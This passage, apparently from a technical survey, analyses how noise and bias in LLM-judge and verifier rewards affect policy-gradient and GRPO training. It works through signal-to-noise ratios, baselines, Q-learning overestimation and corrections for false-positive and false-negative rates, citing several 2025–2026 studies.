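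Averages are the right figures for comparing whole models, provided the models are far enough apart. *MÖVE* warns that its intervals, though narrow, are still comparable to the typical gaps between neighbouring models in its ranking. Averages and their narrow intervals are of little use when a score is used to choose between two answers to one prompt, because that choice depends on the noise in a single grade.

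Agreement also depends on the rating scale and the task. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* asks its judge whether a solution meets specific requirements and which step is responsible. Over ten evaluations of ten solutions, the decisions about responsible steps agreed at a rate of 0.997, even higher than the verdicts on the requirements, though the sample is small. These narrower questions leave less room for a judge to change its standard than "how good is this answer, from 1 to 10?"

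Combining many narrow verdicts can reduce noise further. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) derives the size of the reduction under the assumption that every criterion has independent noise with the same variance τ². If the reward is the weighted average of the criteria, its noise variance is τ²/M_eff, where

M_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Five equally weighted criteria give M_eff = 5. If one criterion has weight 4 and the other four have weight 1, M_eff = 64/20 = 3.2. The paper presents this as a heuristic, not a guarantee of reliability. The errors may well be correlated, especially if the judge grades all the criteria in one call and one misreading affects several of them. If the noise in any two of five equal criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6τ², compared with 0.2τ² under independence.

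How researchers define agreement can also make a judge look more or less stable. In *Loupe* (2026), a system that trains agents to generate videos, a judge scored every step of 1,000 runs three times. The paper reports 93.6% consistency, counting a step as consistent if its highest and lowest scores differ by at most 0.1. How strict this threshold is depends on the range of scores a step can receive. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026), scoring the same record a second time typically changed a count by 1. The largest category had a median of 64 opportunities per run, and a change of 1 matters much more in a category with only three or four.

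Sampling settings explain some of the rest. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran twelve judge models with three prompts at temperature 0, repeating each judgment five times. Agreement was at least 95.54% for every combination of model and prompt. Patel and colleagues used temperature 1, which by itself should produce more variation. Small models such as Gemma2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o, so a judge's size and general ability are poor predictors of its repeatability.

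Reasoning before the verdict can also affect how much a judge varies. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) judged 400 code changes five times each, using the same rubrics with and without reasoning. The verdicts varied less without reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning involves more random choices that could change the verdict. The test didn't compare accuracy, so the more consistent setting could still be less accurate. The paper also notes that if the software writes a new rubric each time, verdicts can also vary because the requirements differ.

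These studies differ from *ODRPO* in judge, task, scale and statistic, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. A developer who needs to know how noisy a particular judge is has to measure it with the settings used in training. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges in wargames and grading, reruns each of its judges on the same submissions and counts how many outcomes change, which it calls the noise floor. It can then check whether replacing the judge or its software changes more outcomes than a rerun does. The reruns took place six weeks after the original runs, so the noise floor would also include the effects of any changes the provider made to its service in between.

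### Signal and noise in a group of answers

Chen and colleagues use LLM judges as rewards in group-relative training, where only differences between answers to the same prompt count. They therefore compare judge noise with the spread of the answers' mean scores. A single-call score is an answer's mean score plus redrawn noise. If the noise is independent from call to call, it is uncorrelated with the mean scores, and the variances add:

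single-call variance within the group = variance of the mean scores + judge noise.

Subtracting the group average from every score, as group-relative training does, leaves the single-call variance unchanged. The squared signal-to-noise ratio, SNR², is the variance of the mean scores divided by the judge noise. Substituting from the line above gives

SNR² = (single-call variance − judge noise) / judge noise = (single-call variance / judge noise) − 1.

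Suppose scores from a single judge call have a variance of 1.5 across a group of answers, and judge noise accounts for 0.5 of that. The answers' mean scores then have a variance of 1.0, so SNR² = 1.5/0.5 − 1 = 2, and the signal-to-noise ratio is √2, or about 1.41. Two independent gradings of the whole group would have a correlation of 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67.

The two answers from the earlier example have a much lower SNR². A's grade never changes, so its variance is 0, and B's grades have a variance of 8.64, which makes the average judge noise 4.32. The mean scores, 7 and 5.6, have a variance of 0.98 (dividing by the number of answers minus one), so SNR² is 0.98 / 4.32, or about 0.23.

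The link between the ratio and the correlation also lets us estimate the ratio in Patel and colleagues' test. A correlation of 0.59 between two calls corresponds to SNR² = 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4. The estimate is rough because Kendall's W uses ranks and the ratio uses scores.

To estimate the ratio, Chen and colleagues take a fixed set of prompts, score each answer J times with identical settings, and calculate the variance of each answer's J scores. The average of these variances is the judge noise. They calculate the single-call variance as if they had picked one of the J scores at random for each answer, because training grades each answer only once.

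Chen and colleagues' method gives a judge that grades at random an SNR² of zero on average, although a particular estimate can be slightly above or below zero because the sample is finite. A simpler method would average each answer's J scores and use the variance of those averages as the signal, but the averages would still contain noise equal to the judge noise divided by J. With J = 4, the random judge would appear to have an SNR² of 0.25.

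Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, although they call it an imperfect diagnostic. They use it to screen changes to the judge model, the grading prompt, the amount of reasoning and the number of criteria per call, so that they can reject versions in which noise accounts for most of the apparent differences between answers. They don't try to maximize it.

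The ratio depends on both the judge and the set of answers being scored. If training makes the answers more alike, their mean scores move closer together and SNR² falls, even if the judge's noise stays the same. A judge that passes the screen at the start of training may therefore fail it later. An overall ratio can also hide prompts on which the judge can't separate the answers at all, because the method averages over prompts before dividing.

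### Repeatable judges can be wrong

Fixed errors count as signal in the signal-to-noise ratio because they are part of the mean scores. Suppose the developer of the judge with a mean-score variance of 1.0 and a noise variance of 0.5 adds a bonus for long answers. If the bonus is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 1.0 within the group, the variance of the mean scores doubles to 2.0. SNR² rises from 2 to 4, although the reward is now a worse measure of quality. A scorer that only counts words has no noise, so its ratio is infinite whenever the answers differ in length.

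The Gemini judge in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* also gave identical scores on exact repeats, so its ratio would be infinite too. But its score changed by two points when the travellers appeared in a different order. Repeating the same call cannot reveal such an error. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and say their screen does not establish agreement with experts or replace expert review and tests in training.

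Some researchers therefore report repeatability and agreement with people separately. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small models grade each answer from 0 to 100 three times, counts how often all three grades are identical, and separately compares the grades with human ratings. *Loupe* also asked five people to score 100 steps. The judge's score was within 0.1 of the human score in 91.8% of the 500 comparisons. Unlike the 93.6% repeatability, this agreement is evidence that the judge is accurate.

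A second judge is cheaper than human raters and can expose some fixed errors. In *RubricAtlas*, the second judge's scores were 8.0 points lower on average, but it ranked the agents in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.87). An error that lowers every score equally doesn't affect comparisons between answers. Agreement between the judges is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because two models can both give higher scores for the same irrelevant feature.

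*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of language agents that can think and speak continuously, used two judges from different model families, and they reached opposite conclusions. The first judge preferred the continuous mode for all seven models tested, by up to 8.4%, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. The second preferred the other mode for all seven, and the correlation between the two judges' rankings of the models was only 0.07. When the researchers removed the models' private reasoning, which a user would never hear, from the transcripts and used the first judge again, most of the continuous mode's advantage disappeared for six of the seven models, so the first judge had mainly been rewarding that reasoning.

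## Why training on expected reward needs only the average score

When a policy trains on expected reward, fresh noise in each judge call doesn't change the average direction of the updates. It does make each update less reliable, so training needs more answers or judge calls to make the same progress. The proof is short, and its conditions show where noisy scores can do more harm.

### The gradient with a random score

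For a prompt x, write r̄(x, y) for the mean score of answer y. The policy's expected score is

J = Σ π(y | x) · r̄(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Changing the policy's weights changes the probabilities but not the mean scores, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · r̄(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) · r̄(x, y).

The last step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π. The result is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so a developer can estimate it with REINFORCE, which samples answers and averages ∇log π(y | x) · r̄(x, y).

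In practice the developer has only R, the score from one judge call. But for a given prompt and answer, ∇log π(y | x) is a fixed vector, so it can move outside the average over judge calls:

E[∇log π(y | x) · R] = E[∇log π(y | x) · E[R | x, y]] = E[∇log π(y | x) · r̄(x, y)].

The expected gradient is the same as if the judge had returned its mean score every time. This holds even if the noise is larger for some answers than for others, and for any noise distribution with a finite mean.

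Developers usually subtract a baseline v(x) from the score. This doesn't change the expected gradient either, because the probabilities sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(y | x) zero. The baseline does change the variance of the gradient estimate. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that in a limiting case the best constant baseline is the long-term average reward.

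Judge noise adds a separate term to the variance:

variance of the gradient = variance with mean scores + E[‖∇log π(y | x)‖² · Var(R | x, y)].

Averaging k independent calls per answer divides only the last term by k, while averaging over N sampled answers divides both terms by N.

The result extends to tasks with a reward at every step. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards with independent, zero-mean noise, and gives a bound on the added variance that grows with the number of steps and shrinks with the number of sampled runs. A lemma in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) covers an estimate of total reward that adds up rewards step by step, continuing after each step with probability γ. Noise adds at most σ²/(1 − γ) to the variance of this estimate, where σ² is the variance of one reward and 1/(1 − γ) is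 the average number of rewards in the sum. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100σ².

### The two answers, worked through

Suppose the policy gives answer A with probability sigmoid(z) and answer B otherwise, where z is the logit of A relative to B. At z = 0, the two answers are equally likely, and the derivative of log π with respect to z is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The baseline is 6.3, halfway between the mean scores of 7 and 5.6.

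With mean scores, sampling A gives 0.5 × (7 − 6.3) = 0.35, and sampling B gives −0.5 × (5.6 − 6.3) = 0.35. Every sample says to make A more likely, by the same amount. With single judge calls, the results are as follows:

| Sampled answer and grade | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A, graded 7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| B, graded 8 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| B, graded 2 | 0.2 | 2.15 |

The average is still 0.35, but 30% of samples now push towards B. The variance is 1.08, so the standard deviation is about 1.04. The average is two standard errors above zero when 2 × 1.04/√N = 0.35, which gives N of about 35.

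Without a baseline, the gradient with mean scores would be 3.5 for A and −2.8 for B. The average is still 0.35, but the variance is 9.92 before any judge noise. Judge noise adds the same 1.08, for a total of 11.0, and the developer would need about 360 samples. A poor baseline can therefore add more variance than a noisy judge.

### More judge calls or more answers

In the version with a baseline, all the variance comes from the judge. Grading each answer four times cuts the variance to 0.27, so nine answers are enough instead of 35, but the number of judge calls stays about the same. Without the baseline, grading each answer four times reduces the number of answers needed only from about 360 to 333, and it takes almost four times as many judge calls.

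Suppose that an answer costs a to generate and each judge call costs j. A budget M pays for M/(a + kj) answers with k calls each, so the variance is proportional to (V_answers + V_judge/k)(a + kj), where V_answers is the variance with mean scores and V_judge is the part that one judge call adds. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best k = √[(V_judge / V_answers) × (a / j)].

Extra judge calls make sense when generation is expensive or the judge is very noisy. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for computer-use agents, found that rerunning a judge on the same input at temperature 0.7 flipped 6–9% of its verdicts. The average variance of a pass/fail verdict on a fixed input is half the rate at which two independent verdicts disagree, so judge noise is about 0.03 to 0.045. If half of all runs pass, the total variance is 0.25, and a judge noise of 0.04 leaves 0.21 for real differences in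 the mean verdict between runs. With a baseline of one half and gradient vectors of similar length, the formula suggests about four calls per run if a run costs as much as 100 calls, and one if a run costs the same as a call.

Timor and colleagues also study this choice, but they count only the cost of rewards. If one run's rewards cost c and have noise variance σ²(c), then under a fixed budget the noise adds variance proportional to c · σ²(c). Averaging independent calls makes σ²(c) proportional to 1/c, so the product is constant, and the noise adds the same variance whether the budget goes to more runs or more calls per run. More runs would still be better, since they also reduce the variance that remains with perfect scores. Including the cost of generating runs would favor fewer runs with more calls each.

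Their other cases show why a moderately accurate judge can be poor value. Suppose the noise variance falls linearly from 4 at almost no cost to zero at a cost of 10. The product of cost and variance is then 3.6 at a cost of 1, 10 at a cost of 5, and 0 at a cost of 10, so very cheap scores and perfect scores are both better value than mid-priced ones. If some noise remains however much the developer pays, the better choice by this calculation is to use the cheapest scores and do more runs.

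More answers can come from the same prompts or from new ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound under which, if every answer takes the same compute, it is best to use one answer per prompt and as many prompts as possible. Group-relative training can't do this because it needs several answers per prompt to compare. Reading a long prompt also takes compute, and further answers to that prompt can reuse the work. In the paper's model of compute use, the best number of answers per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio between the compute needed to read the prompt and the compute needed to write an answer, so multiplying that ratio by eight multiplies the best number of answers by four.

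Some answers need more calls than others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* allocates calls in proportion to each answer's score variance to keep the largest error in any answer's estimated mean small. It reports reaching the same worst-case error with almost half the calls of the closest practical alternatives. For a gradient, the sum of the errors matters more than the largest one, so the best allocation is proportional to the standard deviation times the length of ∇log π. If two answers have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and gradients of equal length, the worst-case rule allocates calls in the ratio 1:9, while the gradient rule allocates them 1:3.

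Extra judge calls also have diminishing returns, since halving the error takes four times as many. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which evaluates solutions to research-level mathematics, compared averages of a few judge runs with an average of 64. Eight runs were enough to bring the mean difference below 5% of the scale, or half a point out of ten. Chen and colleagues grade each answer only once in training and, much as in the proof, describe judge noise as a source of variance with no systematic direction.

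### How the conditions can fail

The proof assumes that, given the prompt and the answer, the judge's randomness is independent of the randomness used to sample the answer. This fails if the judge and the policy share a random seed. Suppose the judge gives B an 8 when ξ ≤ 0.6 and a 2 otherwise, and the policy uses the same ξ to sample B when ξ ≤ 0.5. Then B always scores 8 when it is sampled. The expected gradient becomes 0.25 × (7 − 8) = −0.25, and training moves towards B even though B's mean over independent calls is 5.6. Using separate seeds for the judge and the policy prevents this.

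Saving scores for reuse, like reusing a seed, turns noise that would be redrawn each time into a fixed error. If the software stores B's first grade and returns it from then on, a run has a 60% chance of getting only 8s for B, with an expected gradient of −0.25, and a 40% chance of getting only 2s, with an expected gradient of 1.25. The average over many runs is still 0.35, but more sampling within a single run can't recover it.

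The rule for repeating calls must not depend on the grades either. Regrading only the answers that score below 5 inflates B's mean, much as resubmission does. Regrading them once raises B's mean to 7.04, just above A's.

The uncapped speed-up reward discussed earlier fails the finite-mean condition because its average is infinite. Even when the mean is finite, the estimate of 35 samples may not make sense. If the developer rewards the square root of that speed-up, the mean is 2 but the variance is infinite. The gradient is still unbiased, but the usual standard errors are not a useful measure of its accuracy.

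The scorer must also stay the same for training to pursue one objective. The change of judge discussed earlier raised B's mean to 7.4, which would change the expected gradient at equal probabilities from 0.35 to −0.10. Each update is correct for the judge in use at the time, but the later updates undo the earlier ones.

None of this makes the mean score a good measure of quality. Timor and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate, measured against the true reward, is

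(variance of one run's estimate) / K + ‖gradient of the average fixed error‖²,

where K is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the first part. If the judge always gives B two undeserved points, its mean becomes 7.6 and the estimates settle ever more firmly on −0.15. An extra two points for both answers would do no harm, because they would cancel.

Fixed errors can also weaken the gradient without reversing it. The error-prone checker discussed earlier adds only 0.7 points of reward per point of accuracy, and a theorem of El Mansouri and colleagues implies that it multiplies the gradient of the plain average reward by 0.7. With a KL penalty, this has the same effect as training on a perfect checker with β divided by 0.7 (about 43% larger), so the policy stays closer to its starting model and ends up less accurate.

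### Value functions and the trouble with maximums

Many methods train a second network to predict the reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, uses such a value function mainly as a baseline. Developers fit it by squared error, which also leads to the mean. For any prediction v,

E[(R − v)²] = Var(R) + (r̄ − v)².

The first term doesn't depend on v, so the best prediction is v = r̄. For B, predicting 5.6 gives an expected loss of 8.64, while predicting 8 gives 14.4. Minimising absolute error would instead give B's median, 8.

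Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this by fitting a network to the noisy rewards and training on its predictions. They tested it on four simulated robot tasks with Gaussian noise added to the reward. At the highest noise level, the average improvement over the better of two baselines was 176% of the gap between that baseline and a random policy. With no added noise, the method did about 8% worse. The predictor removed the kind of noise a judge adds, but it introduced errors of its own, which recur whenever the same situation does. These errors could be larger for a language model, because it seldom writes the same long answer twice and the predictor therefore has few repeated grades to average.

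The argument fails when a method takes a maximum over noisy estimates. Q-learning, for example, estimates the total reward expected after taking each action in a given state. It trains each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) explains that the method therefore estimates the expected maximum when it should estimate the maximum expected value. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the expected maximum is never smaller than the maximum expected value.

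If the next state offers actions A and B and the estimate for B is a single grade, the maximum of the two estimates is 8 with probability 0.6 and 7 otherwise. That maximum averages 7.6, although the better action is worth only 7. The overestimate enters the estimate for the previous state and can spread to earlier states.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, report an early result by Thrun and Schwartz. For errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the overestimate can reach γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) with n actions, where γ is the discount on future reward. For ten actions, ε = 1 and γ close to 1, that is about 0.82. They also prove a lower bound that doesn't need random errors at all. If all n actions are truly worth V, and the errors average zero across the actions but have an average square of C, the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(n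 − 1)). With two actions and errors of +1 and −1, it is V + 1. A deterministic scorer can therefore cause the same bias.

In their tests on Atari games, a deep network trained by Q-learning sometimes vastly overestimated its future rewards, and in two extreme cases its scores fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another. In the example, choosing with one grade of B and evaluating with an independent one gives 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.16, which is too low instead of too high. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes this underestimation as a known property of the double method. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) adds that Double DQN removes only part of the upward bias, because it does not fully separate selection from evaluation. A value function that predicts the current policy's average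 reward avoids this problem because its target contains no maximum.

### Steps that need more than the average

Software often applies a formula f to each score R before computing the gradient. Training then maximises the average of f(R), which generally differs from f applied to the average. For example, if a developer converts grades to pass or fail with a pass mark of 5, answer A might always pass and answer B pass 60% of the time, so training favours A. If the pass mark is 8 instead, A never passes and training favours B. With a pass mark of 5, a majority vote over many calls would pass both answers almost every time, hiding a difference that the average pass rate would show. *OSReward* also argues for soft labels weighted by confidence over hard votes, but leaves testing them to future work.

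Combining criteria can have a similar effect. For some tasks, Chen and colleagues have the judge score four to six criteria from 1 to 7 and take the geometric mean, so that a high score on one criterion can't easily make up for a low score on another. Suppose three criteria always receive a 4 and a fourth receives a 1 or a 7 with equal probability. Each criterion has a mean score of 4, but the geometric mean averages about 3.71. The judge's inconsistency therefore lowers the policy's average reward, even if the answer is no worse.

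The effect of clipping is harder to see because it depends on how far the policy has already moved. PPO and related methods stop raising an answer's probability once it has grown past one limit, and stop lowering it once it has shrunk past another. Suppose a batch contains many copies of B, and earlier updates have already pushed B's probability below the lower limit. With mean scores, every copy has an advantage of −0.7, so clipping removes all their updates. With single calls, clipping removes the updates from copies graded 2 but not from those graded 8, which have an advantage of 1.7. Averaged over all the copies, this leaves a push of 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02 in B's favour. El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping with a noisy checker and found that it stabilised training but didn't correct the bias from the checker's errors.

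Dividing by a group's standard deviation also breaks linearity, since noise in one answer's score changes the weight of all the others. Keeping only the highest-scored answer favours answers that were scored too high by chance, and exponential weights such as exp(r/β) count an answer's high grades more than its low ones.

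## Noisy scores in training that ranks answers within a group

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, judge noise changes the size of every advantage in the group. In small groups, it can also reverse which answer training favours.

### What the division does

For a large group of answers, let V be the variance of their mean scores and N the judge noise. Single-call scores then have a variance of V + N, and SNR² is V/N. If the judge returned mean scores, GRPO would divide each answer's distance from the group average by √V. With single calls, the distance is the same on average, but GRPO divides it by √(V + N). The expected advantage therefore shrinks by the factor

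√V / √(V + N) = √(SNR² / (1 + SNR²)).

The factor is √0.5, or about 0.71, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1. It is 0.76 at the SNR² of about 1.4 estimated earlier for Patel and colleagues' judge, and 0.30 at an SNR² of 0.1.

As noise increases, it makes up more of the advantages' variance. The advantages don't get smaller, because the division always gives them a variance of 1. At a ratio of 1, half of that variance comes from real differences in mean score and half from the judge's randomness.

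The worst case is a group of equally good answers. Suppose eight answers each have a mean score of 7 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting the group's average would leave advantages of around 0.1, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales them up to around 1, as large as in a group whose answers differ by several points. These random advantages average to zero over many groups if the noise has the same distribution for every answer, but each one still moves the policy. A scorer that always returned an answer's mean score would give all eight a 7 and cause no update.

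In small groups, noise can also change the direction of the update. Take the earlier example, in which A always scores 7 and B scores 8 with probability 0.6 and 2 otherwise. In a group of two, the division turns any gap into +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. B wins 60% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though its mean score is 1.4 points lower. If half the group are copies of A and half are copies of B, A's expected advantage depends on the group's size:

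| Group size | Expected advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 |
| Very large | 0.32 |

With mean scores, A's expected advantage would be 1 at every group size. When every copy of B scores 8, the standard deviation is 0.5 and A gets a full −1. When some copies score 2, A is usually above average, but the larger standard deviation reduces its advantage. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would give A an expected advantage of 0.7 at every group size.

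### Which kind of spread helps

Training does need scores that differ between answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers a policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. When the variance is small, the gradient is tiny, and it can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives are tiny too.

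A reward model can therefore rank answers correctly and still give the policy very little to learn from, as when it scores good answers 0.501 and bad ones 0.500. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. The variance of the rewards also depends on the policy, so a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward could beat training on the true reward if the proxy had a higher variance.

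Their reward models are deterministic, so all the spread is between answers. With an LLM judge, only V counts as reward variance in their sense, because expected-reward training depends only on mean scores. A judge that picks a grade from 1 to 10 at random has a single-call variance of 8.25, but the policy learns nothing from it. A developer who chose the judge with the most widely spread grades could end up with the noisiest one. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales noise and real differences by the same factor.

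### Random errors in pass/fail scores

For pass/fail scores, a single number describes how much of the signal is left. With the error rates used earlier (ρ⁺ = 0.1 for false positives and ρ⁻ = 0.2 for false negatives), correct answers average only 0.7 points more than wrong ones. In general, this gap is

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which statisticians call Youden's index.

If the developer knows both rates, a simple formula restores the gap:

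corrected reward = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

In the example, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The individual rewards are still noisy, and dividing by 0.7 roughly doubles their variance. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, J is only 0.1, and dividing by it increases the variance a hundredfold.

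The idea predates language-model training. El Mansouri and colleagues take it from 2013 work by Natarajan and colleagues on training classifiers with wrong labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work on perturbed rewards by Wang and colleagues. They described the errors with a table of flip probabilities and derived an unbiased reward for Q-learning.

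If a method subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, because the subtraction already removes the shift by ρ⁺. This doesn't identify which passes were mistakes, but it restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, since errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty. In the example, a developer could get the same update by multiplying β by 0.7 and the learning rate by 1/0.7.

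Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies ∇log π by ρ⁻ if the answer passes and by ρ⁻ − 1 if it fails. With ρ⁻ = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so the average update points in the same direction as the error-free gradient. Subtracting a constant baseline of 0.8 from the raw score gives the same weights. A constant baseline never changes the expected gradient, so any benefit over the raw score must come from lower variance or from avoiding group normalisation.

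### Why GRPO needs another adjustment

Standard GRPO cancels the correction completely. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any shift or stretch applied to all the scores. If three of eight answers pass, the passing answers get an advantage of 1.29 and the others −0.77, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues avoid this by passing their corrected values straight to the training loss.

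El Mansouri and colleagues instead keep the correction and replace the divisor. They show that errors multiply GRPO's expected gradient for a prompt by

J × (standard deviation of correctness / standard deviation of the noisy score).

This is the earlier factor √(SNR² / (1 + SNR²)) applied to pass/fail scores. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, it is 0.56 for a prompt that the policy answers correctly 10% of the time, 0.70 at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.17 at 99%. Because the factor differs between prompts, a single change to the learning rate can't compensate for it on all of them.

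The right divisor would be the standard deviation of true correctness, which the developer can't observe. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate its square by subtracting the variance that random errors should cause from the variance of the corrected rewards. At 50% accuracy, the corrected rewards have a variance of about 0.505, and subtracting the 0.255 caused by errors gives the true variance of 0.25.

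This works well with many answers, but a group of eight gives a rough estimate that can be negative. If seven of eight answers pass in the example, the estimate is −0.09, and the method replaces it with a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.01, the failed answer would get an advantage of −12.5, compared with −2.65 in ordinary GRPO. When all eight answers are in fact correct, exactly one fails about a third of the time, so in those groups the adjustment heavily penalises a correct answer.

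### How well the corrections work

El Mansouri and colleagues ran most of their tests with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and flipped correct pass/fail rewards at known rates. Without flips, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% accuracy and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69%. With flips, the results were as follows.

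| ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helped in every row. But Llama with corrected rewards beat Llama with perfect rewards, by up to 5.35 points. The corrected update is at best equal to the error-free one on average, so removing bias can't explain that gap. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. The error-free run may also have used settings that were far from the best for that model.

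They then used real reward models, turning each score into a pass or fail and estimating the error rates on a fifth of the training data. With AceMath-7B-RM, which rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones, the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.52% to 59.21%. The gains on programming problems were only 1.49 and 0.13 points, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs. A deterministic reward model makes the same mistakes every time, and the correction leaves them in place, so the gains must come from the larger weight on the reward.

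The tests with standard GRPO are harder to interpret. With one real reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.47% without correction, 72.82% with corrected rewards and the usual division, and 79.12% with corrected rewards and the new divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop to 72.82% as evidence that the correction needs the new divisor. But by their algebra, the usual division cancels the correction, so the first two runs should have used the same updates. A gap of 3.65 points between equivalent methods suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The new divisor's gain over the uncorrected run is smaller, at 2.65 points.

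Cai and colleagues trained three small models and one with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with 16 samples per problem and five random seeds. They report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, with both artificial and real errors, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, lists some of Cai and colleagues' numbers. On 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. An LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. Uncorrected training also damaged general ability, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on a multiple-choice science test from 73.9 to 43.9.

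### Slower learning or a worse result

Two 2026 papers on GRPO with randomly flipped pass/fail rewards seem to disagree about whether these errors change where training ends up. Rad, Filom and colleagues argue in *Rate or Fate?* that errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors lead to a worse end point.

In their simplest case, Rad and colleagues describe training as a smooth process in which the probability w of a wrong answer changes at the rate

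dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy score. If J is positive, w falls until it reaches zero. If J is zero, the scores give no direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed.

However, the slowdown can be severe. Late in training, w is roughly 4/(ηt)² without errors, but roughly a constant divided by ηt if there are any false negatives. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, reducing w to 1% takes about three times as long as without errors, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about nine times as long. A run with errors will therefore be less accurate than one without if both stop at the same step.

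El Mansouri and colleagues add a KL penalty with fixed weight β. In their analysis, each round of training turns the current accuracy p into

new p = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p_ref)/p_ref] × exp(−J/(βσ))),

where p_ref is the starting model's accuracy. If p_ref is 20% and β is 1, repeating this calculation leads to an accuracy of about 68% without errors and about 50% with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. If β is 0.1, both accuracies end up above 99.99%. The worse end point in their proof therefore depends on the penalty being strong enough to hold the policy back.

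The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about regularisation. Rad and colleagues analyse a KL penalty later in their paper, and find that training then stops at an accuracy below 100% that depends on J.

Their experiment used no penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers, flipped the test results at various rates, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. Afterwards, the results were:

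| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
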